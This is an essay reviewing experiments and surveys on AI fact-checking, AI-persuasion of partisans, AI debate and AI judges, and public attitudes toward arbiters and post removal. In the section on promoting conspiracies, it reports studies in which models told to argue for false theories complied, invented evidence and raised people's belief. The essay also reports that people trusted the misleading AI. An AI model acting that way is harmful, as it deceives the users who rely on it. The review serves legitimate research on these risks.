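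Guohou Shan, Sunil Wattal and Jason Thatcher found the opposite in a study that the University of Colorado publicised in April 2026. According to Leeds School of Business' *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives*, they showed 370 social media users in the United States and Britain news posts about subjects such as vaccines, immigration and taxes. An AI, a human or nobody had checked each post, and its poster had either a good or a poor reputation. The AI label reduced belief in false news more than the human one did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about the same to both and gave more weight to the source's reputation. *ONLINE MISINFORMATION AND FACT-CHECKING* (Shan, 2024) adds that the AI's advantage among progressives was greater when the poster had a good reputation.

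Thatcher suggests that conservatives trust humans because they find them familiar and predictable, while progressives may trust the technology. Hegemann's findings are evidence against a settled difference of this kind between the two groups.

A third experiment helps to explain the conflict. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) showed eight posts to each of 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter in May 2023. Half the posts were false, and four of the five groups saw warnings on these. Depending on the group, the warnings came from the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI. All four kinds of warning reduced trust in the false posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, the AI's warning lowered trust by 0.14 and the fact-checkers' by 0.12, a difference too small to show that either worked better.

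But the average combined different results for people who trusted news organisations and people who distrusted them. Among those who trusted them, the AI's warning worked no better than the others. Among those who distrusted them, it had an effect of 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for warnings from fact-checkers and 0.20 for those from other users. Political leaning made no reliable difference to which warnings worked. However, only about 400 of Horne's participants were conservatives, spread over five groups, so the study could have missed a moderate political difference.

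| Experiment | Participants | Alternatives to the AI | Main measure | Where the AI label did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds School of Business | 370 in the US and Britain; news from 2020 and 2022 | A human fact-checker | Belief in false news | Among progressives |
| Horne | 2,049 Americans, May 2023 | Fact-checkers, other users, the platform | Trust in false posts | Among people who distrust news organisations |
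| Hegemann | 1,450 Republicans, September 2025 | Fact-checkers, other users | Likes, shares and comments | Against fact-checkers, by 1.3 points |

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, and on conservatives they are compatible. A 1.3-point advantage would look like "about the same" in an experiment with 370 people. If each person saw only one kind of label, dividing them by two countries, three kinds of label and two political camps leaves about 31 in each group. Hegemann had roughly 3,600 views of misleading posts for each kind of label. She had no Democrats in her sample, so she can't say whether an AI label would have helped more or less with them.

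Timing may explain some of the remaining differences. *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) starts from a 2020 experiment in which AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false stories. Most of the news in the two-country study also predates ChatGPT's release. Someone who read "checked by AI" in 2020 may have pictured the software that took down people's posts, while in 2025 many would have thought of a chatbot they used every day. Still, Chung and colleagues had found by 2023 that an AI label reduced bias among partisans, so conservatives did not simply warm to AI in 2025.

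Which human source the AI is compared with probably matters more. Hegemann cites a 2019 survey in which 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers tended to favour one side, so an AI can do better than fact-checkers among Republicans without being very popular with them. Part of the public similarly distrusts scientists who write about climate change or COVID-19. Shan and colleagues also compared an AI with a human fact-checker, but half their news and some of their participants were from Britain, where conservatives may not particularly distrust American fact-checkers.

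The best explanation is therefore that an AI label helps most with people who distrust the human alternative, whatever their politics. This explanation fits Horne's data well and Hegemann's reasonably well. It doesn't account for why progressives in the two-country study preferred the AI, but that study was much smaller than the other two.

### When the label names the model

Most of these experiments labeled the verdict only as "AI". On X, the answer comes from Grok, which has a famous owner. Renault and colleagues tested whether naming the model matters in a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Verdicts from Grok and Perplexity made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When participants knew which model had produced the verdict, their reactions split by party for Grok but not for Perplexity.

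This may be the most important result for a real dispute on X. Grok and Perplexity are both machines, so a general belief that machines are objective should have helped both. That belief seems to hold only until people have a reason to connect a particular machine with a political side. Renault and colleagues also found that Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for a fact-check, and that the opposite was true of Perplexity. Reactions to Perplexity may not have split in the experiment because fewer people had an opinion about it.

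In *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?*, whether an AI fact-checker came from the United States or China also affected how credible people found the news it had flagged.

A platform could hide the model's name to avoid these reactions, but then users could not learn the model's record or notice when its owner changed it. A better approach may be to choose the evidence with the reader in mind. Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, gave 682 Americans a partisan false story, followed by an AI verdict that cited a source from the reader's own side, the other side or a third party. Citing the reader's own side worked better when the false story also favoured that side.

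A Republican who believes that Renee Good ran over the agent might therefore listen to an AI that quotes a conservative outlet saying she did not. This resembles the "only Nixon could go to China" effect in the simulations of authorities debunking claims. The approach requires such a source, and there may not be one yet when news is breaking. Dana and Ben would also find it harder to check the AI together if it picked different sources for different readers.

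### When the verdict is wrong

An arbiter can do damage when people believe it, as an early experiment with ChatGPT shows. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw ChatGPT 3.5's verdict with every headline, and some could click to see it. Others saw fact-checks written by humans, and a control group saw only the headlines. One set of participants said whether they believed the headlines, and another said whether they would share them.

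ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines but confirmed only three of the 20 true ones. It called four true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13, often because it had no information on whether the event had happened. People who saw its verdicts were no better than the control group at telling true headlines from false ones. Their discernment was 4.5 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, mostly by making people more confident in true headlines.

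The harm came from particular verdicts. When ChatGPT called a true headline false, belief in it fell by about 13 points. When it gave an "unsure" verdict on a false headline, belief rose by 9 points, perhaps because readers took this to mean the headline might be true. But people were 11 points more willing to share true headlines it had confirmed.

The experiment mostly measured the effect of a weak fact-checker, ChatGPT 3.5. It does not show that people accept corrections from humans and not from AI, because the human fact-checks contained different and better information, and DeVerna and colleagues did not tell participants who had written them. ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

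Newer models do better because they are right more often, but people still follow them when they are wrong. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, tested two chatbots built on GPT 5.1 with web search on 705 Americans. One chatbot searched left-leaning outlets and was instructed to express left-leaning principles, and the other did the same with right-leaning outlets and principles. Participants saw examples of the outlets each chatbot used. They rated their trust in a headline from 1 to 5, asked the chatbot at least one question about it, then rated their trust again.

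The bots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the bot and on whether the headlines were true. The first of two studies, with 412 people, gave these average changes in trust:

| Headline | Bot was right | Bot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True | +0.93 | −0.96 |
| False | −0.78 | +0.45 |

When the bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. Wrongly calling a false headline true had a smaller effect, but still raised trust. These figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate a bot must be to do more good than harm. If it judges one true and one false headline correctly, the gap in trust between them widens by 0.93 + 0.78 = 1.71 points. If it gets both wrong, the gap narrows by 0.96 + 0.45 = 1.41 points. The two effects balance when the bot is right 1.41 / (1.71 + 1.41), or about 45%, of the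 time. At 90% accuracy, the gap widens by about 1.4 points on average.

The estimate leaves out "unverifiable" verdicts, which usually lowered trust in a headline whether or not it was true. It also assumes people would react the same way to a bot that was often wrong, but they might not once they noticed its errors. Even so, the accuracy needed to improve people's beliefs on average is far lower than anyone would want from an arbiter. A bot that is right 70% of the time would easily meet that threshold while misleading people about three headlines in ten.

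The bots' politics made surprisingly little difference. People moved towards correct verdicts even from a bot they saw as being on the other side, and for false headlines the bot's leaning had no effect. The one exception, in the first study, was for true headlines that favoured the other side. Trust rose less if the bot also seemed to belong to that side, and more if it seemed moderate. The difference was fairly small, but an arbiter is meant for this situation, where someone hears that an unwelcome claim is true from a machine they think is on the other side.

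Both bots had instructions to cite fact-checkers such as Snopes if possible, so the right-leaning one was less partisan than a real partisan chatbot might be. Participants could probably also guess that the researchers expected them to change their ratings after talking to a fact-checking bot, so some of the change may have been politeness.

### From a survey to an argument

A person who lowers her trust in a headline from 4 to 3 counts as accepting the verdict because she has moved towards it. But she does so in private, about a claim that a researcher picked, and nobody will remind her of it the next day. The experiments generally take place in one sitting, so they can't test the prediction that trust declines when an arbiter keeps ruling against one side, or show whether a correction lasts more than a few minutes.

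What people report can also differ from what they do. In Horne's experiment, trust in a false post and willingness to share it were only weakly correlated (0.3). Hegemann's imitation of Facebook is an improvement because it recorded clicks, but her participants knew their real friends would never see those clicks.

Participants also lose nothing by being wrong. Manghi, in *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, tried to change that by paying 76 people at a laboratory in Rome for correct answers. They judged 30 news items in blocks of ten. At the end of the session, one item from each block was drawn at random, and they received €5 for each drawn item they had judged correctly. For the last ten items, they also saw an AI's estimate of the probability that the item was true.

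The money and the AI's estimates together did not remove the bias. Accuracy stayed about the same, and people's mistakes followed their politics more closely once the estimates appeared. They were more likely to accept false news that suited them and to reject true news that did not. The AI may not have caused this increase in bias, because it always came last and the news items changed between blocks. The sample was also small, at 76 people. Still, the result counts against the idea that people would follow an AI if they had a reason to care about being right.

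Money doesn't reproduce the effect of arguing with another person, and none of these experiments showed the same verdict to two people who disagreed and then asked the loser to admit being wrong to the winner. Researchers could easily run that experiment. They could pair Democrats and Republicans who gave opposite answers about whether Good's car touched the agent, let each pair agree on an arbiter, and see whether the loser would sign a joint statement or correct a public post. Comparing the signed statements with private ratings would show how many people had accepted the verdict but would not admit it.

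Agreeing on the arbiter might be the hardest step. In their second study, He and colleagues let 293 people choose which of the two bots would check their headlines; 89% of the liberals chose the left-leaning bot, and 64% of the conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

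## Experiments in which people discuss a disputed claim with an AI

Most participants in the attribution experiments read a verdict and could not reply to it. In a conversation, someone who rejects a verdict can explain why, and the AI can respond to that reason. Suppose Ben has watched one clip several times and is sure it shows the car hitting the agent. A fact-check written for everyone may not mention that clip, but a chatbot can ask him what he saw in it and describe what another camera recorded at the same moment.

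### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that standard rebuttals of conspiracy theories fail because they don't address the believer's own evidence. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people who hold the same one may rely on different evidence. So the researchers asked each participant to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The AI, GPT-4 Turbo, condensed this into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The AI then tried to talk the participant out of the belief in three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. A control group discussed an unrelated subject with the same AI, and everyone in both groups knew they were talking to a machine.

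Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and by 12.3 points more in the second, or about a fifth of its starting level. It had not recovered when the researchers asked participants in the first study again after ten days and after two months. The conversations reduced belief even in theories about fraud in the 2020 election (by 10.6 points) and about COVID-19 (by 11.8 points). They had less effect on people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, and on people who distrusted AI or institutions. Most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards. In the first study, 27% of those who discussed it dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

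These exact figures are now in some doubt. In 2026 the journal *Science* attached a warning to the study, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which reports that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The main finding still looks sound. The researchers' corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, has 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190 and still shows a drop in belief of about 20% that lasts two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

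The effect seems to come mostly from the evidence the AI presents. In a follow-up, *Just the facts*, it disappeared only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without offering any counterevidence. The effect also occurred when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Discussing the claim with an AI reduced their confidence in it more than a simple statement that it was wrong, and the firmest believers changed the most. But the simple statement is a weak comparison, because even a short AI answer can include evidence. Grok's short answer about Renee Good, for example, mentioned a photo and eyewitness testimony.

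Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They recruited people with conspiratorial views about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, within eleven days of each event. Some participants discussed their theory with an AI, some read a list of the known facts, and some talked to the AI about something else. Discussing the theory lowered belief by about 7 points more than the unrelated chat did, and by about 6 points more than the list did. The effect was about the same for Republicans and Democrats.

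The seven-point effect is roughly half that of the 2024 study, probably because the AI had less evidence to offer. Almost nothing was publicly known about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI relied less on facts and more on advising people to wait for them. That is good advice from an arbiter in the first days after a shooting, but it leaves the dispute open. The conversations also did not increase participants' trust in the official explanation of the Trump attack.

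### Talking people into one

In all these experiments, the researchers chose which conclusion the AI argued for. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The AI then argued against the theory with half of the participants and for it with the other half. In three of the experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. A separate AI fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false.

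The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Participants' belief in a theory fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it and rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it. The gap between these two effects is small enough to be chance. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, and its safeguards made almost no difference. The model argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, and belief rose by 11.9 points. One participant's belief that the government controls people's behaviour by spraying chemicals from aircraft rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation full of fabricated evidence.

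People also thought better of the AI that misled them than of the one that debunked the theory. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after conversations promoting the theory, compared with 0.37 after conversations debunking it. The gap was small, and it narrowly missed statistical significance in the second experiment. But in both experiments, participants rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger, more informative and less adversarial. Costello and colleagues suggest that this was because participants had picked theories they half believed, so the debunking AI had to challenge their judgement. More worryingly, participants rated the two AIs as about equally unbiased, although one had instructions to mislead.

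The damage was reversible. After the promoting conversations, the researchers told participants in writing that the AI might have lied to them, and an AI then rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the study. But this correction came within minutes, from an AI that had the whole transcript, whereas someone misled by a chatbot at home is not told that it might have lied.

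In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when promoting a theory fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when debunking one stayed at 11.0. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model would not argue for the theory. In many of these, it presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it was less convincing than before.

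It still convinced some people, because true statements can mislead. To convince Dana that Renee Good ran the agent over, an AI could tell her that he was standing close to the car, that Good drove off while he was there, and that Reuters saw what looked like contact, and just leave out that he was still on his feet afterwards. This answer would pass a test that checked whether each sentence was true.

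The fourth experiment tested four of the most advanced models at the time, which were again allowed to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when the researchers told the models to argue for the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | False claims among those supporting its case | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
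| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so people who talked to it believed the theory less afterwards. Newer models have since replaced all four, and the results may not apply to them. Still, the results show that a company can build a capable model that resists such instructions, and that three leading companies had not.

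Participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Debunking lowered the share who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22 points. Promotion raised the share who would post in favour by at most 9 points. People seem more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe privately. But none of the participants had defended the theory to followers beforehand, so they could change sides without the embarrassment that Dana would face on X.

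### Persuasion is not adjudication

Nearly every AI in these experiments was given a conclusion and had to find arguments that would make people accept it, whereas an adjudicator has to weigh the arguments and work out the conclusion. The 2024 study is therefore good evidence that people will move towards a well-argued answer, but it provides little evidence of whether the AI would have chosen the right answer if nobody had told it what to argue.

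Changing one's mind after talking with an AI also doesn't show that the AI was right. By Bayes' rule, being persuaded is evidence for the AI's answer only to the extent that the AI persuades people more often when it is right than when it is wrong. GPT-4o moved people about equally far toward right and wrong answers, so an ordinary change of mind was almost no evidence that its answer was correct.

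Very large changes of mind may be slightly stronger evidence that the AI is arguing the true side. In the first of the four experiments, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, the same as Dana got from a single verdict by an arbiter she had never tested. But the difference may have little to do with truth. Nearly all the theories were false, so the AI arguing the true side was almost always arguing against a conspiracy theory, and people may find it easier to drop a suspicion completely than to become certain of one. An experiment that included real conspiracies could separate the two explanations.

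GPT-5.2 came closest to adjudicating, because the operator's instructions did not determine which side it took. A user who saw only her own conversation could not tell such a model from one that took the side its operator chose.

### Two AIs on opposite sides

Dana would be harder to mislead if she also heard from a second AI that was trying to prove the first one wrong. In Robin Hanson's proposed debates, an LLM decides who has won. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), the judges were people who already had opinions on the subject. These 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks.

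Rahman and colleagues collected 448 sessions in each of two conditions. Each judge first rated a claim true or false. In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either of them. In the other condition, the judge questioned a single GPT-4o adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The judges then gave a final answer.

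| Judges | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped mainstream and sceptical judges equally, which is encouraging for an arbiter that has to serve both sides of a dispute. But it was clearly better than the single adviser only for mainstream judges, who were easier for a wrong adviser to mislead. When the adviser wrongly contradicted a correct answer, mainstream judges kept that answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptical judges.

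The same data suggest that being persuaded by an adviser is only weak evidence that the adviser is right. An adviser that contradicted the judge changed the judge's mind 75% of the time when the adviser was right and 51% of the time when it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Someone who initially gave the adviser a 50% chance of being right should therefore raise that to only about 60% after being persuaded.

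Debate also made people's confidence more realistic, though not by enough to rely on. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence in an answer and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). Lower scores are better, and always answering "50%" would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than that baseline, and 0.335 after talking to a single adviser, which is worse than the baseline.

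Much of debate's advantage comes from how bad the single adviser was. Across all the sessions, judges ended up correct about 84% of the time after an adviser that was right and about 37% of the time after one that was wrong. If the adviser is right with probability *q*, and people respond to it in the same way, then:

judges' accuracy = 0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*)

When *q* is about 0.70, this matches the 70.1% that judges reached after debates. An adviser that was right 90% of the time would bring the judges to about 79%. Debate is therefore most useful when people have no idea whether the adviser is honest, which is what partisans complain about with chatbots. If they could establish that an arbiter was right nine times in ten, they would do better to listen to it alone than to a debate.

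Judges who had been highly confident in a wrong answer corrected it in a third of the debates. Such judges corrected it 42% of the time with a single adviser, but the difference could be due to chance.

A newer experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern on less obviously partisan subjects. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known points of science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser brought no improvement. Judges chose between two answers, so guessing would have been right half the time. Their starting accuracy was lower than that partly because, by design, about half of them began with a false general belief about the subject. In another version, which combined the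 weighted votes of several judges for each debate, accuracy reached 65.3%.

### AI models as judges of a debate

People ask too many questions on X for a human to judge a debate about each one, so Rahman and colleagues also tried AI judges. GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of debates, about as often as the human judges. When the researchers gave it a persona copied from one of those humans, including the person's age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, it was right 77.3% of the time. When the debaters also knew the persona and could adapt to it, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time.

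If Dana had an AI with her own profile judge on her behalf, she would have little reason to regard its decision as her own. After debates, AI judges with personas agreed with the humans they imitated only 66% of the time. Two unrelated judges with the same accuracy rates as the AI judges and the humans would agree about 61% of the time if they made their errors independently. The persona made the AI more accurate, for unclear reasons, without making it much like the person.

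The newer experiment gives less reason to rely on AI judges. When Carro and colleagues had models judge their debates without assigning the models any prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Larger panels of AI judges did not reliably help. On panels of similar judges, those in the minority abandoned correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern, which supports the case for choosing checkers who don't all think alike.

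### A statement both sides can endorse

An AI can also help two camps without ruling for either. The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind tested in 2024, drafts a statement that people who disagree can all endorse. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach understanding through discussion. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

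1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts a set of possible group statements, perhaps 32 of them.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's written opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were ballots in an election and shows the group the winning draft, or several of the best for a real vote.
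5. The members criticise the chosen statement, the system writes new versions in response, and they vote again.

The process takes about 15 minutes. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those written by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements gave minority views weight in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave them somewhat more. The simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. As the voting-age example suggests, this is a good method for disputes of value and policy.

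On a question of fact, a vague answer can win the election, just as it can meet Stray's standard of equal approval. Suppose two people prefer the draft "the car touched him", two prefer "it missed him", and a fifth prefers "the footage leaves room for doubt", which is the other four's second choice. The third draft beats each of the others by three to two. The procedure has no step that checks the facts, so this draft would win by the same margin even if a new video settled the matter, as long as the five people's opinions stayed the same.

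The winning text may also hide the disagreement. Dana and Ben could both sincerely sign "the agent was dangerously close to the car", with Dana meaning that the agent had put himself there and Ben meaning that Good had nearly killed him. Neither would have changed their mind about whether the car touched him. A group that shared a false belief could even more easily endorse a false statement unanimously.

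A mediator could still help by finding the one or two facts on which Dana and Ben actually disagree, as the AI representatives that Goldhaber proposes would do. They could then take only those facts to an arbiter.

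## Surveys on who should judge facts and whether false posts should be removed

In the experiments, researchers chose the AI and presented it to people, but on X, Dana would first have to want its opinion. Surveys can show how many people seek an AI's view of a disputed claim, whom they would rather believe, and whether they want platforms to remove false posts.

### Who checks facts with AI

Few Americans go first to an AI chatbot to check election news. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,036 US adults in July and August 2026 and asked where they "generally go first to check" whether news about the midterm elections is true. Only 4% named an AI chatbot, up from almost nobody in 2024, while 37% named an internet search. Some of those searches also end with an AI's answer. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 60% of adults said they read the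 AI summaries above search results.

Pollsters who asked about broader habits got higher figures. The newsletter anchorchange and the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, polled American voters in May 2026. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a survey from the same month. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2025 Digital News Report* (2025) covers 48 national markets, and Press Gazette gives the report's figure for chatbots.

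| Poll | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, July–August 2026 | 1,036 US adults | A chatbot is the first place they check election news | 4% |
| anchorchange, May 2026 | US voters | They have used AI to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter | 9% |
| Reuters Institute, 2025 | People in 48 markets | They would check a doubtful claim with a chatbot | 9% |
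| Caucus AI, May 2026 | 1,892 US registered voters | They plan to seek political information from chatbots | 15% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | They use chatbots to search for information | 42% |

Many people look things up with a chatbot, but far fewer ask it about politics. Among voters in the anchorchange poll who had used AI for political information or might do so, 43% would use it to check claims and 44% to summarise news or political topics. Pew also found that only 8% of adults use Grok, so the people who tag it on X are a small and probably unusual part of the public.

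Trust in AI's answers is low but rising. When AP-NORC asked how confident people were that information from AI is reliable and factual, 9% were extremely or very confident, 41% were somewhat confident, and 49% had little or no confidence, down from 64% in 2024. A change in wording may explain why trust doubled, from 7% to 15%, on another AP-NORC question. In 2024 the pollsters asked whether people trusted a chatbot to provide accurate information about the election's outcome, and in 2026 they asked about "AI-powered search results".

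In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, summarised by AI Directory (2026), 21% of Americans trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, 49% trusted it only some of the time, and 27% hardly ever did. Because the middle group is so large, the same opinions can easily be reported as trust or as distrust.

Poll results also depend on whether pollsters count all voters or only those who use AI. 660 AM The Answer's *Poll* (2026) describes a June survey of 2,585 people in which 57% of voters had little or no trust in AI to give accurate and unbiased information. In the anchorchange poll, 59% of voters who used AI for political information trusted what it told them. But only 9% of voters had used it that way, so those who trusted it make up about 5% of the electorate. They may also have trusted AI before they asked it about politics, since people who distrust a chatbot have little reason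 to do so. Fortune (2024) interviewed a conservative businessman who used ChatGPT almost daily for marketing emails but would never ask it about the presidential election. "I just don't think AI produces truth," he said.

Many people suspect AI tools of a political slant, but they don't all suspect the same one. About half the voters in the anchorchange poll thought AI tools were biased, and 40% of that half, or about one voter in five overall, thought the bias was liberal. This group probably includes many of the people an arbiter most needs to persuade.

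### Whom people would rather believe

AP-NORC asked people how likely they would be to consider information factual if various groups had verified it. The share who said extremely or very likely was 49% for scientists, 39% for an academic institution, 19% for federal agencies, 17% for the media, 13% for a business, and 9% for "an AI bot or agent". Two-thirds said verification by an AI would be unlikely to convince them, the worst result on the list. Only 11% would probably consider something factual because most people think it is true.

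People surveyed in other countries also favored journalists over AI. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 38% said they would check a doubtful claim with a news source they trusted, 14% would use social media, and 9% would ask a chatbot. In the 2026 edition, according to Press Gazette, a fifth of people trusted chatbots' answers, while 37% trusted the news generally.

The Collective Intelligence Project's results seem much more favourable to AI. The project surveyed 1,052 people in 68 countries, and nearly 38% believed AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*. CleanTechnica (2026) quotes the project's finding that 58% trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives.

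People can trust a chatbot more than a politician without trusting it much, however. Someone who would rate her chatbot four out of ten for trustworthiness and her representative two belongs to the 58%, but she would be unlikely to let the chatbot settle an argument. Americans also rate AI above politicians on some questions. In the AP-NORC poll, 16% said that chatbots' results are always or often based on facts, compared with 10% for policymakers' decisions and 12% for either party's campaign messages. But for information about the government, 15% trusted the president a great deal or quite a bit, and only 7% trusted a chatbot.

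The project also found that people trust AI tools while distrusting the companies that make them. In the United States, Pew found that only 8% of adults have a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 5% have that much confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. This distrust may not extend to a chatbot that answers questions about recipes, but one that decides which posts stay up would be using its owner's power.

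### What people would remove

In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) asked 2,564 Americans in late 2021 to act as moderators. Each participant judged 16 invented cases of someone posting misinformation, four each about election denial, vaccines, the Holocaust and climate change. For each case, participants chose whether to remove the posts or do nothing, and whether to leave the poster's account alone, issue a warning, or suspend the account temporarily or indefinitely.

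This was a conjoint experiment, in which the researchers described each case by several features and varied each feature at random. The features were who wrote the posts, the writer's party and number of followers, whether the posts were misleading or completely false, whether the writer had done this before, and what harm had followed. Because the features varied independently, any difference in how often people removed posts by repeat offenders and by first offenders must come from the repetition.

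Participants removed posts in most cases. They removed 71% of the posts denying the Holocaust, 69% of those denying the election result, 66% of those against vaccines and 58% of those denying climate change. They were more reluctant to suspend accounts, with rates from 51% for Holocaust denial down to 35% for climate change denial. Three features had the largest effects, given here in percentage points:

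| Change in the case | Effect on removing the posts | Effect on suspending the account |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change denial → Holocaust denial | +13 | +16 |
| No harm → severe harm, such as deaths | +9 | +19 |
| First offence → repeated offence | +4 | +17 |

The author's identity and party made little difference. Participants were no more inclined to remove posts by people from the other party, which gives some hope that the public could agree on fair rules. Whether a post was completely false or only misleading also made little difference. The public might therefore care less about an arbiter's finer distinctions in accuracy than about the harm a post does and its author's history, which a verdict on a single claim doesn't include.

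The averages don't show how sharply the parties differed. Only a small minority of Democrats left the misinformation up, while Republicans were almost evenly split on three topics and mostly did nothing about climate change denial. This may be partly because Republicans more often believed the posts. For example, 84% of Democrats but only 32% of Republicans rejected the claim that the 2020 election was stolen from Trump. Participants with accurate beliefs were much more likely to remove posts, but Republicans with accurate beliefs still removed fewer than Democrats did. This suggests that an arbiter that convinced everyone of the facts would reduce the disagreement about removal but not end it, because people would still disagree about how much free speech is worth.

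Two features of the design probably made removal look more popular than it would be in practice. Participants could not put a warning label on a post, so some who chose removal may have wanted something milder. More importantly, the researchers told participants that the posts were false or misleading and what harm had resulted. A moderator on X does not know either of these things for certain, and people who lose a factual dispute deny that their posts were false or misleading. The study is good evidence of what Americans want done with posts known to be false, but little evidence of whom they would let decide that a post is false.

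### How opinion has moved since

Pew has asked Americans several times whether the government should restrict false information online, even if this limits freedom of information, or protect that freedom, even if people can then publish falsehoods. Pew Research Center (2021) found that 48% supported restriction. Scripps News reports that support reached 55% in 2023, 16 points higher than in 2018. It had fallen to 51% by early 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online* (2025). Support for restriction by technology companies was higher, but it had also fallen, from 65% to 60%.

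Opinion seems to depend partly on who would do the restricting. Democrats' support for government action fell from 70% under President Biden in 2023 to 58% under Trump in 2025, while Republicans' support rose slightly, from 39% to 43%. Trust in federal agencies as a source of information about the government changed even more. AP-NORC found that the share of Democrats with at least a moderate amount of trust fell from 72% to 41% between 2024 and 2026, while the Republican share rose from 26% to 49%. Support for an official arbiter is likely to shift between parties after an election.

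In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, people in Britain and Germany were the most likely to say that social media companies remove too little content that is false or harmful but legal. Americans were split, with the right saying that companies remove far too much and the left saying the opposite.

### Two polls that seem to conflict

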